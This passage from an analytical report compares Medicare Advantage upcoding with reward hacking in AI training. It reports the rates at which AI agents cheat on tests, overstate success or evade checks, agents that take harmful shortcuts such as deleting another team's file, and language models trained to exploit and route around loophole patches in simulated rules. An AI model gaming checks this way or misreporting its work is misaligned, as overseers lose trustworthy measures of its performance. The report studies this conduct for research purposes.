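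| Kouremetis | Passes by 22 models that involved cheating | 37% |
| Transluce | Real coding sessions with severe cases of overstating success or evading checks | nearly 2% |
| Gray Swan | Runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios | from 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The rates have different denominators. If a model makes 1,000 attempts, passes 200 and cheats on 126 of them, it has cheated on 63 percent of its passes but perhaps only 13 percent of its attempts. The testers also define cheating differently. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case that Gray Swan counts, in which an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. Deleting the file was a harmful shortcut, but it has less to do with fooling a scorer than stealing the answers does.

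Only Kouremetis's figures directly measure how much of a score is real. The models passed 41.5 percent of the challenges on average but solved 26.1 percent without cheating, so about 63 percent of the passes were genuine. That percentage is a share of the whole score, whereas the capture index is a share of the gain from training. It may also understate the models' ability, because a model that cheated on a challenge might have been able to solve it honestly. An earlier check by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

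Cheating rates also depend heavily on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested agents built on six leading models. A third of the agents cheated in the first round after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, as did 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed.

Differences within a single test are therefore more informative than differences between tests. In Gray Swan's scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, compared with 14.1 percent for the older Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5), but a difference as large as the one between the Gemini 4 models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is unlikely to be due to chance. Some developers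 seem to have reduced cheating, at least of the kinds that Gray Swan tests. The studies that Rogero collected disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often.

### Measuring without a gold reward

The capture index for small trained policies, 41 to 66 percent, is only superficially similar to the share of Medicare Advantage's coding intensity that came solely from chart reviews and health risk assessments, which was about half. The Medicare figure compares one programme's records with another's, not with patients' actual health.

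Anyone calculating a capture index for Medicare must first decide what the gold reward should be. In the earlier example, 40 of every 100 people are obese enough to qualify for the diagnosis, traditional Medicare records 20 of them and Medicare Advantage records 39. If the gold reward is an accurate record, all 19 extra diagnoses are real and the index is 0. If it is an accurate payment, none of the 19 counts as a real gain and the index is 1, because Medicare pays for them twice, as it did for Mr Smith. AI researchers must also choose a gold reward, but they do so before the experiment starts and can then apply it to every answer.

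That advantage mostly disappears outside the laboratory. Developers have no gold reward for the work that agents do for customers, and testers have to look for cheating in records of what the agents did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses another AI model to search these records and treats its counts as minimums, because the model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such judgements by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that software can detect automatically when an agent uses one.

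## Whether revising the formula stops the gaming

CMS and AI developers can both respond to gaming by changing the measure. CMS has cut every insurer's scores, changed which diagnoses count and stopped counting some records. If insurers switch to other diagnoses, each change should lower payments only temporarily.

### The same cut for every insurer

Under the 5.9 percent coding adjustment, Medicare pays an insurer correctly only if its scores are 6.3 percent higher than its enrollees would have had in traditional Medicare, because 1.063 × 0.941 ≈ 1. The table shows what Medicare pays other insurers for a patient whose correct payment is $1,000 a month. The top and bottom rows roughly match the extremes among the ten largest insurers in 2024. The last column uses a 9.3 percent cut, which would bring the 2026 average down to traditional Medicare's level.

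| Insurer's scores compared with traditional Medicare | Payment after a 5.9 percent cut | Payment after a 9.3 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent lower | $866 | $834 |
| The same | $941 | $907 |
| 10.3 percent higher (projected 2026 average) | $1,038 | $1,000 |
| 20 percent higher | $1,129 | $1,088 |

A bigger cut would correct the average but take more from insurers that are already underpaid. It would also do little to discourage coding, since a diagnosis that added $2,000 before the 5.9 percent cut still adds $1,882 after it. The $59 shortfall for an insurer that codes like traditional Medicare may push it to record more diagnoses, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute suggested.

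Some of the commenters who asked CMS to cut the heaviest coders' risk scores by more said that the uniform cut benefits large insurers at the expense of small ones. Separate rates would target the cuts better, but an insurer whose enrollees really were sicker than average could also get a large cut. A few commenters wanted CMS to cut only the part of the score that comes from diagnoses, since insurers can't inflate the rest. CMS replied that the law requires it to adjust risk scores.

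The adjustment reached 5.9 percent in 2018 and stayed there. *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, by Correa and Patil, reports that even after this cut, coding raised payments by about 4 percent in 2018 and 2019 and about 10 percent in 2022 and 2023. As coding grew, the cut offset a smaller share of its effect on payments. Correa and Patil attribute the growth to insurers adapting with new technology and better methods. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show that the cut itself provoked any of the extra coding.

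### Dropping some diagnoses and merging the weights of others

The V28 formula, which CMS phased in from 2024, changes how much CMS pays for individual diagnoses. For example, Kaur and colleagues note that CMS stopped paying for protein-calorie malnutrition and for angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. CMS also gave related conditions the same weight, so diabetes with complications now adds no more to the payment than diabetes without them.

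Giving simple and complicated forms of a disease the same payment weight removes the reward for exaggerating its severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient with simple diabetes costs an extra $1,500 a year and one with complications costs an extra $2,600. If Medicare pays those amounts, an insurer gains $1,100 by adding a complication to a diabetic patient's record. If 80 percent of diabetic patients have the simple form and Medicare instead pays the average extra cost, it would pay $1,720 for each diabetic patient, and the insurer would gain nothing by adding the complication.

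The drawback of equal weights is a less accurate prediction. The insurer now makes $220 on each patient with simple diabetes and loses $880 on each one with complications, which gives it a new reason to prefer healthier patients. Equal weights also still reward the insurer for finding diabetes in the first place.

V28 has still done much more than the uniform cut. MedPAC put coding intensity at 17 percent in 2023, the year before the phase-in began. It was then growing by 0.7 points a year, a rate that would have brought it to about 19 percent in 2026. MedPAC instead projects 10.3 percent, which implies that V28 removed nearly 9 points, or about 2.9 points per year of the phase-in. Correa and Patil add that the heaviest coders lost the most, so V28 was also better targeted.

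CMS officials' estimate from 2022 diagnoses also shows a large fall, but it holds those diagnoses fixed, so it measures the effect of V28 before insurers respond. MedPAC's figure for 2024 comes from actual payments under V28, but the formula was only one-third phased in that year.

### How fast insurers are adapting

There is little evidence yet on how insurers have responded to V28. Correa and Patil report that companies now sell training programmes, coding manuals and AI software designed for it. They expect insurers to adapt as they did after 2018, because an insurer still earns more by recording more diagnoses. The new products show demand for help, but not that the help works. At least one response, UnitedHealth's decision to drop the toe test, went in the direction CMS wanted.

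CMS expects average MA risk scores to rise by 2.5 percent in 2027 before normalisation, based on their recent trend. Scores in traditional Medicare rose by about 1.8 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. If coding explains the difference, it is still raising MA scores relative to traditional Medicare by about 0.7 percentage points a year, much as it did under the old formula. This comparison is rough because changes in who enrols also affect MA's average.

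At 0.7 points a year, insurers would take about 12 years to undo the effect of V28. At the rate the overpayment grew between 2019 and 2022, they would take four or five. Either way, V28 will probably keep Medicare's payments lower for years, though nobody has yet observed a full year of payments under the complete formula.

*Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (Enache and Rose, 2026) proposes a way to spot adaptation sooner by measuring how early in the year each new diagnosis appears, as well as how often. Suppose that 10 of 100 MA enrollees get a new diagnosis with nine months of the year left, and 5 of 100 people in traditional Medicare get it with six months left. Averaged over all 100 people in each group, the time spent with the diagnosis that year is 0.9 months in MA and 0.3 months in traditional Medicare, a gap of 0.6 months. If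 the gap widens after CMS revises the formula, insurers may have started looking for that condition.

The method can also compare severe and mild forms of one disease, such as dementia, to look for exaggeration. Enache and Rose tested it only on simulated data, where it recovered the differences they had built in. It was less sensitive than a standard measure to diagnoses that traditional Medicare had missed.

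### What CMS changed for 2027 and what it left alone

The update that CMS shelved in April 2026 would have refitted the V28 weights to 2023 diagnoses and 2024 costs. CMS went ahead with its plan to ignore unlinked chart review records, with one exception. The table breaks down the effects on payment.

| Effect on 2027 payments | Proposed in January | Final in April |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in benchmarks, mainly from traditional Medicare's costs | +4.97% | +5.33% |
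| Updated local prices | not yet known | −0.17% |
| Quality ratings | −0.03% | −0.03% |
| New weights and normalisation | −3.32% | −1.12% |
| Ignoring unlinked records | −1.53% | −1.53% |
| Total | +0.09% | +2.48% |

CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Advance Notice* (2026) states that normalisation alone would have lowered payments by 1.50 percent under the old weights. The new weights therefore accounted for about 1.8 points of the proposed cut. CMS values a 2.48 percent change in payments at just over $13 billion, so 1.8 points comes to roughly $9.5 billion.

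CMS argued that the new weights would be more accurate. It still considers the old ones accurate enough, because predicted costs for large groups fall within 10 percent of actual costs, but it admits they are "waning". It also warned that waiting longer would make the eventual change more disruptive. Many insurers and other commenters accepted the case for newer data but wanted a delay or a gradual phase-in. They said sudden losses would hurt smaller plans and force insurers to reduce benefits or raise premiums. AJMC (2026), a managed-care news outlet, quotes a spokesman for the insurers' association AHIP as saying that nearly flat funding while medical costs rise fast could mean benefit cuts for 35 million people.

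Opponents also objected to lower weights for common chronic illnesses. The new weights for kidney and lung disease were 14.3 percent lower on average. CMS attributes most of the changes to more intensive coding in traditional Medicare between 2019 and 2024. When doctors record kidney disease in more patients, the additional cases are probably milder, so the average cost of a recorded case falls. The new weights would have lowered payments to insurers to reflect that. Under the old weights, Medicare still pays for a kidney diagnosis according to what such patients cost in 2019, relative to everyone else.

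The growth in coding exposes a weakness in any update. CMS uses traditional Medicare as its standard because most doctors there have had no reason to add diagnoses. But CMS notes that incentives there have changed as more doctors join value-based care, which lets them earn a share of savings. Those savings are often measured against a target that depends on patients' diagnoses. If doctors in traditional Medicare code more because of these incentives, refitting the weights brings some of the gaming into the standard.

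Newer data can bring in other distortions. In 2024 traditional Medicare spent extraordinary sums on skin substitutes, which cover wounds that won't heal, for about 56,000 people. That spending raised the proposed weights for skin conditions by 42.9 percent, even though Medicare was about to cut the products' prices by 90 percent. When CMS recalculated the weights with the lower prices, the rise shrank to 9.5 percent.

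Commenters were right that this had distorted the weights. Many also believed it had held down the weights for unrelated illnesses, and CMS found that it had for some, such as kidney disease. But correcting the prices would have lowered overall MA scores by a further 0.1 percent, so the flaw wasn't the reason insurers stood to lose money.

### Whether insurers can bring the excluded diagnoses back

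Insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked records in 2023 for use in 2024 payments. CMS couldn't match about 85 percent of them to any reported service, even when it allowed the dates to differ by three days.

Most commenters opposed a complete exclusion. They said that technical problems sometimes prevent insurers from linking a valid diagnosis to a visit, especially at small and regional plans, and that some clinical contacts never generate a claim. CMS answered that insurers must report every service whether or not anyone bills for it, and that they can then link the diagnosis to that report. It did accept that an insurer may struggle to link records from before a patient joined. Unlinked records therefore still count for people who were with a different MA insurer the year before, but not for people who come from traditional Medicare. Without this exception, payments would have fallen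 by 1.78 percent instead of 1.53 percent. (The January figure in the table is also 1.53 percent, but only by coincidence. It had no exception and used the new weights.)

One commenter warned that insurers could convert unlinked records into linked ones to recover the money. This seems likely to some extent, because CMS believes that most of the records either belonged in a proper report of a service or could be linked to an existing one. Insurers have until at least 31 January 2028 to submit data for 2027 payments. CMS replied that it wanted trustworthy data, not a particular fall in scores. By that standard, a converted record is a success, since CMS can see which visit it came from. But Medicare will resume paying for the diagnosis, whether or not anyone treated the condition.

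Some supporters wanted CMS to exclude linked chart reviews as well, along with home assessments that didn't lead to treatment. That would be harder to get around, because the insurer would need a doctor or nurse to record the condition during another visit. It would also discard more true diagnoses.

### Which diagnoses to drop

CMS dropped malnutrition and angina partly because insurers could report them too freely. Kaur and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test to use by itself. They assume that CMS can't redesign its whole formula, since regulators find large departures from standard practice hard to defend. It can only choose which diagnoses to include and then fit their weights by ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights:

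quantity to minimise = average squared error + λ × sum of squared weights

Raising λ shrinks the weights towards zero. As in the earlier insurer model, insurers then respond to the published weights by adding a diagnosis more often if it pays well or is cheap to record. Kaur and colleagues judge each formula by its average squared error after that response.

A case with one diagnosis shows why shrinking can beat dropping. Suppose, in invented units, that the accurate weight is 1 and the insurer inflates its reporting by an amount equal to the weight. The overpayment is then the inflation times the weight, or the weight squared. If the diagnosis also has a variance of 1, the error that CMS could have avoided is:

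avoidable error = (1 − weight)² + (weight²)²

The first term is the accuracy lost by using the wrong weight, and the second is the overpayment squared. At the full weight of 1, the error is 0 + 1 = 1. Dropping the diagnosis also gives 1 + 0 = 1. At half weight, the error is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31.

With many diagnoses, a single λ has to suit all of them. Kaur and colleagues prove a limit on how far the error can exceed that of the best possible set of weights:

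extra error ≤ predictive loss − relief from gaming + mismatch

Predictive loss is the information in the dropped diagnoses that the remaining ones can't supply. Relief from gaming is the harm that CMS avoids by dropping them. Mismatch is large when some of the remaining diagnoses are much easier to inflate than others, because a single λ can't heavily shrink the weights on the easy ones without also shrinking the rest. If a group of diagnoses predicts costs well and insurers can inflate all of them about equally easily, CMS may do best to keep the group and shrink its weights.

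Dropping a diagnosis from the formula works better when a safer one carries nearly the same information. In one of the paper's examples, the diagnosis that predicts cost has a correlation of 0.98 with one that is harder to inflate. CMS also knows only that insurers will inflate the first diagnosis by between 0.5 and 2.5 times its weight. The table gives the extra error in the worst case.

| What CMS does | Worst-case extra error |
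|---|---|
| Keeps the risky diagnosis at full weight and subtracts the expected inflation from every score | 1.00 |
| Drops the risky diagnosis and doesn't shrink the safer one | 0.27 |
| Keeps both and shrinks them | 0.24 |
| Drops the risky diagnosis and shrinks the safer one | 0.17 |

The top row resembles the coding adjustment, which also subtracts an expected amount of inflation from everyone's score. In the model, subtraction would work perfectly if all insurers responded alike and CMS knew exactly how they would respond. Real insurers differ too much for one deduction to be right for all of them.

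Kaur and colleagues then tried their method on simulated Medicare data. They used 5,000 simulated people from software that Enache and Rose had based on a national survey of self-reported illnesses. The data included 30 of the formula's 115 condition categories. Kaur and colleagues treated the published V28 weights as the true ones. To set how easy each category was to inflate, they used research by Kronick and colleagues on how much more often MA insurers report it.

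Kronick and colleagues had assessed a proposal to drop the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to coding intensity. Six of those groups appeared in the simulated data, and the new method kept every category in them. It chose 25 of the 30 categories overall and shrank their weights. After insurers responded, its squared error was about 40 percent lower than that of a formula that shrank the weights of all 30. It also did better than dropping the heavily coded groups, choosing categories only by how well they predict cost, or choosing them only by how hard they are to inflate. The error was lowest with 20 categories, which included only some of the six groups, but it was barely lower than with 25.

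The result is a good argument against dropping diagnoses based on their reputation. It is weaker evidence of how much CMS would gain in practice, because the simulated insurers behave exactly as the method assumes and all face the same costs, which CMS would have to estimate. The model also leaves out insurers' influence on who enrols. If CMS halves the weight of a real and expensive disease, an insurer loses money on everyone who has it, and so has a reason to discourage those patients from enrolling. Shrinking a weight could therefore replace some upcoding with favourable selection.

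### Asking patients and using richer data

CMS could also use information that insurers don't record themselves. Kaur and colleagues cite research on patient surveys. Bellerose and colleagues (2025) found that combining surveys with diagnosis codes made predictions for MA more accurate, and McWilliams and colleagues (2025) studied surveys as a way to weaken the incentive to code. It is harder for an insurer to change how patients describe their own health than to search their charts for forgotten diagnoses.

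Medicare already uses a survey about difficulty with everyday activities to adjust payments to some plans for very frail people. Commenters on the 2027 rates complained of low response rates, which were lower still among people with dementia. They asked CMS to let plans' staff offer help with the form, but CMS kept its restrictions because uneven help could change the scores of some plans and not others. Staff who help a patient answer questions that affect their employer's income would have a conflict of interest much like that of a nurse with a list of suggested diagnoses. Surveys are harder to game than charts but can still be gamed, and the people whose answers matter most may be the least able to give them.

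CMS (2025) said that it was exploring a new formula that could draw on AI and alternative sources of data. A richer formula might predict better and still leave selection as profitable as before. It can also backfire when people respond to it. Kaur and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Handina and Mazumdar that a more flexible prediction model can then perform no better, or even worse. Removing variables would leave insurers fewer to game, and Kaur and colleagues also cite a 2016 paper by Rose, who showed that a payment formula with fewer variables can keep much of the accuracy of a fuller one.

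Other commenters suggested counting diagnoses from several years instead of one. An insurer would then gain less from visiting people each year just to renew a diagnosis, though a wrong diagnosis would also count for longer. Duke-Margolis' *A Vision for Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment* treats coding intensity as a symptom of a system designed around the data and technology of two decades ago. It argues that reform should start from a clear idea of what risk adjustment is for, not only from the aim of better prediction.

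### Closing loopholes in simulated rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested how language models respond to repeated repairs of the rules. They built 32 simulated rule systems from real regulations, leaving out the later amendments that had closed loopholes. They then trained a model to score well under the original rules, without asking it to look for loopholes.

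The model in training received the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote a plan. Another AI model predicted the plan's outcome and scored it. A plan that broke a rule received no reward. The reward for any other plan rose with its rank among plans from the same round, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, an AI model wrote a patch, which the researchers added to the rules for the next round. The model in training never received the real amendments.

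Its plans exploited 61 percent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. The figure for four other models was 46 to 52 percent. Liu and colleagues also tried three methods that search for high-scoring plans without training the model. They ran these methods and the training method on 40 invented rule systems with planted loopholes. Half of the systems were set in realistic institutions and half in fictional worlds.

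| Method | Historical rules | Invented, realistic | Invented, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the score | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Many plans written in one pass | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and varying earlier plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Training did modestly better than the other methods on the historical rules but came third of four in the fictional worlds. The untrained model could already produce many of these plans, perhaps partly because it had read about the real loopholes, though memory can't explain its success in the fictional worlds. What the model learned in training carried over to new rules. After training only on the historical set, the best saved version found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in each invented set than models trained on that set.

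Multiplying the penalties in the scoring criteria by up to 20 delayed the model's first exploit but hardly changed how many loopholes it eventually found. In three of the historical systems, a penalty for drifting from the starting model also made little difference. The most effective defence there was making the model's writing less varied. This cut the share of loopholes found from 70 to 57 percent, but it also limits the exploration a model needs to learn anything useful.

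The researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five systems. The model kept finding new loopholes, although its best scores came early. In at least two of the systems, which were based on the rules for drug patents and credit cards, later plans followed the wording of the patches but kept the mechanism that the patches were meant to stop. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches banned the visible form of an exploit and left its payoff in place. CMS's exclusion of unlinked records has the same weakness, because it blocks one way of submitting a diagnosis without changing what the diagnosis is worth. V28, by contrast, changed the payoff.

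AI models wrote the patches and a simulator determined what worked, so the experiment doesn't show that real amendments fail. The number of loopholes also doesn't measure the damage they do. Many of the later plans scored lower, so the patches may have made exploitation less profitable even where they didn't end it.

### Retraining the reward model

AI developers can also revise the reward. After a round of training, they can have judges compare the policy's newest answers, refit the reward model to those comparisons and train again. This gives the reward model data on the unfamiliar kinds of answer that training produces. The drop in cheating from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's tests would be consistent with such a revision, but the tests can't show whether a revised reward caused it.

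A developer is better placed than CMS in this respect. The new comparisons use outputs from the model that is gaming the metric, so judges can mark down its latest ways of doing so. CMS fits its weights to traditional Medicare, so however often it refits them, they won't reflect the cases that only insurers' searches and screening find. Some commenters asked CMS to use insurers' own records instead, but those records are incomplete.

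How well retraining works depends partly on where each round starts. Suppose longer answers are no better than short ones, but judges slightly prefer them, which adds 0.1 to the weight that the reward model puts on length. Too little data adds another 0.2 at first, and each new set of comparisons halves that second amount. Suppose also that one round of training lengthens answers by the value of the weight. These numbers are invented, and the calculation uses the earlier simple linear model of a policy.

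| Round | Weight on length | Padding if each round restarts from the original model | Padding if each round continues from the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.650 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.775 |

The reward model improves equally whether the developer restarts each round from the original model or continues from the last policy. With restarts, the padding shrinks as the reward model's error shrinks. If each round instead continues from the last policy and measures drift from it, the padding accumulates, because the reward model still rewards length, though less than before. Restarting takes more computing time and discards real improvements that the policy must learn again.

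Even with restarts, the padding never falls below 0.1, because the judges prefer longer answers. More comparisons from the same judges would only teach the reward model that preference more precisely. To remove the remaining padding, the developer would have to change how the judges work, for instance by giving them a way to check whether the extra text adds anything useful.

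## Whether audits and penalties stop the gaming

A new payment formula changes what every insurer earns, whereas an audit recovers money from one insurer for particular diagnoses. A penalty can exceed what the insurer gained. The government has used audits and penalties against MA insurers, and Wang and colleagues have tried both on a language model in training.

### How an audit works

In a risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audit, CMS samples enrollees from one of an insurer's Medicare contracts and asks for medical records that support the diagnoses behind their risk scores. If no record supports a diagnosis, CMS recalculates the payment without it, and the difference is the overpayment.

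The insurer's repayment then depends mainly on whether CMS extrapolates from the sample to the whole contract. Suppose a contract covers 100,000 people, and CMS audits 200 of them and finds an average overpayment of $150. If CMS extrapolates, the insurer repays $15 million, before any allowance for sampling error. Otherwise it repays $30,000 and keeps the other 99.8 percent of the overpayment.

CMS and insurers also disagree about the fee-for-service adjuster, an allowance for wrong codes in traditional Medicare's records. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare have a diabetes code, but only 90 have the disease. Those 90 cost an extra $2,000 each and the other ten cost nothing extra, so the formula pays $1,800 per code. An insurer with the same mix of right and wrong codes receives $180,000, which covers the extra cost of its diabetic patients. If an audit removes the ten wrong codes,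 the insurer is left with $162,000 for the same patients. This is a fair argument for tolerating errors only up to the rate in traditional Medicare.

### Long delays and a lost court case

Audits have been slow. CMS (2026) lists 30 audit reports on 2011 payments that had been "recently issued" as of January 2025. It published results for 2014 and 2015 in March 2026. According to Healthcare Dive, CMS still expected in early 2026 to recover money "soon" from its audits of 2011 to 2013 payments.

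In 2025 CMS announced that it would speed up the audits and cover every eligible contract. It started that summer with 2019 payments. Groom Law Group counts about 550 contracts for that year. CMS also planned to extrapolate under a 2023 rule, which applied to payments from 2018 onwards and left out the fee-for-service adjuster. The government expected the rule to recover about $4.7 billion over ten years.

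Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, struck the rule down. The law firm Mintz (2025) notes that CMS's final reasons for dropping the adjuster differed from those it gave when it proposed the rule in 2018. The judge wrote that insurers would bear "enormous unforeseen costs", which backdating the rule made worse. Healthcare Dive adds that CMS could issue the rule again after consulting properly. The judge therefore ruled on how CMS had made the rule and did not decide whether extrapolation is fair.

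The government appealed in November 2025. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists briefs up to 27 May 2026 and no decision. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* (2026) describes how CMS has continued the audits during the appeal. CMS began auditing payments for 2020 in March 2026 and payments for 2021 in May.

CMS now audits far more contracts than it did for 2011, but Groom Law Group says that under the older rule CMS can't extrapolate and must apply the adjuster. In the example above, that cuts the repayment from $15 million to at most $30,000. Auditing every contract will do little to change insurers' incentives unless the government wins its appeal or issues a new rule. Even the $4.7 billion the government had hoped to recover over ten years comes to $470 million a year, about 2 percent of the $22 billion that MedPAC expects coding to add in 2026.

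### The inspector general's audits

HHS OIG runs its own audits, which focus on diagnoses that are likely to be wrong. HHS OIG's *What's New* (2026) lists two from September, one of a HumanaChoice contract and one of UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that Medicare overpaid the two plans by almost $180 million over two years. Because the auditors chose specific diagnosis codes, the error rate for those codes is a poor guide to the accuracy of the plans' other diagnoses.

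Insurers can dispute what the inspector general says they owe, and CMS makes the final decision on what to collect. The law firm WilmerHale (2025) describes continuing disputes over the method in connection with an earlier audit of a Humana contract. Some of the inspector general's earlier audits also relied on extrapolation, and Mintz points out that insurers who took steps to repay those sums did so under a rule that no longer exists.

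A report from May 2026 found a much clearer error. According to a summary by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, the inspector general reviewed 97 enrollees whose doctors had reported an acute stroke although no hospital had recorded one that year, and found support for none of the diagnoses. If even 3 percent of such diagnoses were valid, a sample of 97 would contain at least one valid case about 95 percent of the time. The inspector general estimates that these codes cost Medicare $462 million in 2021 and recommends changing procedures to prevent the payments. People having an acute stroke nearly always go to hospital, so software could probably flag most of these codes before Medicare paid for them.

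### What the government has to prove

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to it, plus a penalty for each claim. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

In January 2026 affiliates of Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle a case about MA risk scores. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, calls it the largest such settlement so far, well above Cigna's $172 million in 2023. According to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it hadn't reported, then urged doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year after the visit. Kaiser also allegedly tied bonuses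 to these additions and ignored warnings from its own doctors and compliance office. Two former employees who had sued will share $95 million.

Medicare accepts a diagnosis from an outpatient visit only if the condition required or affected care at that visit. The government therefore had to show that the added diagnoses had nothing to do with the visits, whether or not Kaiser's patients had the conditions. It also had to show that Kaiser knew this was against the rules, which is why the internal warnings mattered. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* says the case was about conditions that patients didn't have, but many of the diagnoses could be true under the department's account. Kaiser settled, so no court decided whether it was liable.

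Kaiser's chart reviews in 2022 were the most even-handed in KFF's comparison of insurers. That comparison covers later years than the settlement, but even for the same years it would probably have missed diagnoses that doctors added to old notes, because these can reach CMS without a chart review record.

The government has been less successful against UnitedHealth. In 2017 the Justice Department took over the lawsuit that Benjamin Poehling had filed against the company in 2011. The department accused UnitedHealth of knowingly keeping money it should have returned, which the Act also forbids.

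UnitedHealth's coders reviewed charts without seeing the codes that doctors had already submitted. The company sent CMS the new codes they found. But the coders did not find about 28 million of the codes that doctors had submitted, and UnitedHealth left those in place. The government argued that these codes lacked support, and its expert calculated that deleting them would have cut payments by $2.1 billion. Only about 2 million of the codes contributed to that figure, presumably because most of the others duplicated a condition that another code established.

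In March 2025 Suzanne Segal, a retired judge assisting the court as a special master, recommended a ruling for UnitedHealth. In *Special Master's Report and Recommendation*, Segal (2025) found no evidence that any particular code lacked support, because the government had not compared the codes with the charts. The government's own coding expert conceded that a coder can miss a valid diagnosis when a chart is long, incomplete or hard to read. The government replied that the coders were trained and certified, that they had reviewed many charts twice, and that an insurer can't ignore unfavorable results from its own review. Segal also found no evidence that UnitedHealth had the knowledge that the Act requires.

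A lack of proof that the codes were wrong doesn't mean they were right. The government could have asked experts to check a random sample of the 2 million codes against the charts. A sample of 400 would have been enough to estimate the share of codes that the charts didn't support to within about 5 percentage points.

CMS had also declined to make the insurers' duty explicit. In January 2014 it proposed requiring insurers to design their chart reviews to find errors whether correcting them would raise or lower payment, but it dropped the proposal that May.

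UnitedHealth called the case "wasteful and expensive", according to KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments*. The recommendation in UnitedHealth's favor doesn't bind the trial judge, who gave the Justice Department more time to object, according to AIS Health's *DOJ Gets Extension to Respond to Recommendation in UnitedHealth Risk Adjustment Case* (2025).

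### Whether only the expected fine matters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender who cares only about average profit responds to the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If such an insurer gains $2,500 from a false diagnosis of artery disease, the expected fine must exceed $2,500 to deter it.

| Chance of paying | Total the insurer pays if caught | Expected payment |
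|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| 0.5% | $500,000 | $2,500 |

The insurer breaks even in every row, so all three should deter it equally. The last row needs the fewest audits, which suggests that a government short of auditors should audit rarely and impose large penalties.

Medicare's audits fall well short of making gaming unprofitable. An insurer that only has to repay the $2,500 it gained can expect to come out ahead unless the audit is certain to catch it. Under the False Claims Act, triple damages would come to $7,500, which deters the insurer only if the chance of paying exceeds one in three. A 14-year delay raises that threshold to about two in three, because an insurer that can earn 5 percent a year in the meantime needs only about $3,800 today to cover the $7,500. The Act's additional penalty for each claim would lower these thresholds if courts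 imposed it in full.

Settlements have grown, though. In August 2026 The Villages Health, a Florida medical practice that Humana had bought the year before, agreed to pay $542 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it invented diagnosis codes from 2020 to 2024 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*). With Kaiser's payment and Aetna's $117.7 million, the total is about $1.2 billion. That is between 5 and 6 percent of what MedPAC expects coding to add in 2026 alone, even though Kaiser's payment covers ten years of alleged conduct.

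### Fining a model during training

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues tested Becker's prediction on the Qwen policy that they trained against a Qwen proxy. They audited a random share of the answers that the policy wrote in training. An answer that escaped the audit kept its proxy score, while an audited answer received:

reward = gold score − fine rate × (excess − tolerance)

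The excess is the proxy score minus the gold score. The fine applies only when the excess is above the tolerance. About 10 percent of the starting policy's answers had an excess above the tolerance.

In a hypothetical example, an answer has a proxy score of 3 and a gold score of 1, and the tolerance is 1.5. The proxy score exceeds the gold score by 2, which is 0.5 over the tolerance. With an audit rate of 2 percent and a fine rate of 50, the answer's final score if audited is 1 − 25 = −24. With an audit rate of 20 percent and a fine rate of 5, it is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The expected fine is 0.5 in both cases.

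Because the gold reward was now part of the training, it was no longer a neutral measure of quality. Instead, two judge models from another family compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on 300 prompts.

| Condition | Share of answers audited | Fine rate | Win rate against the starting policy | Empty share of score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | none | 66.6% | 41% |
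| Gold score replaces proxy score, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted at suspicious answers | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |

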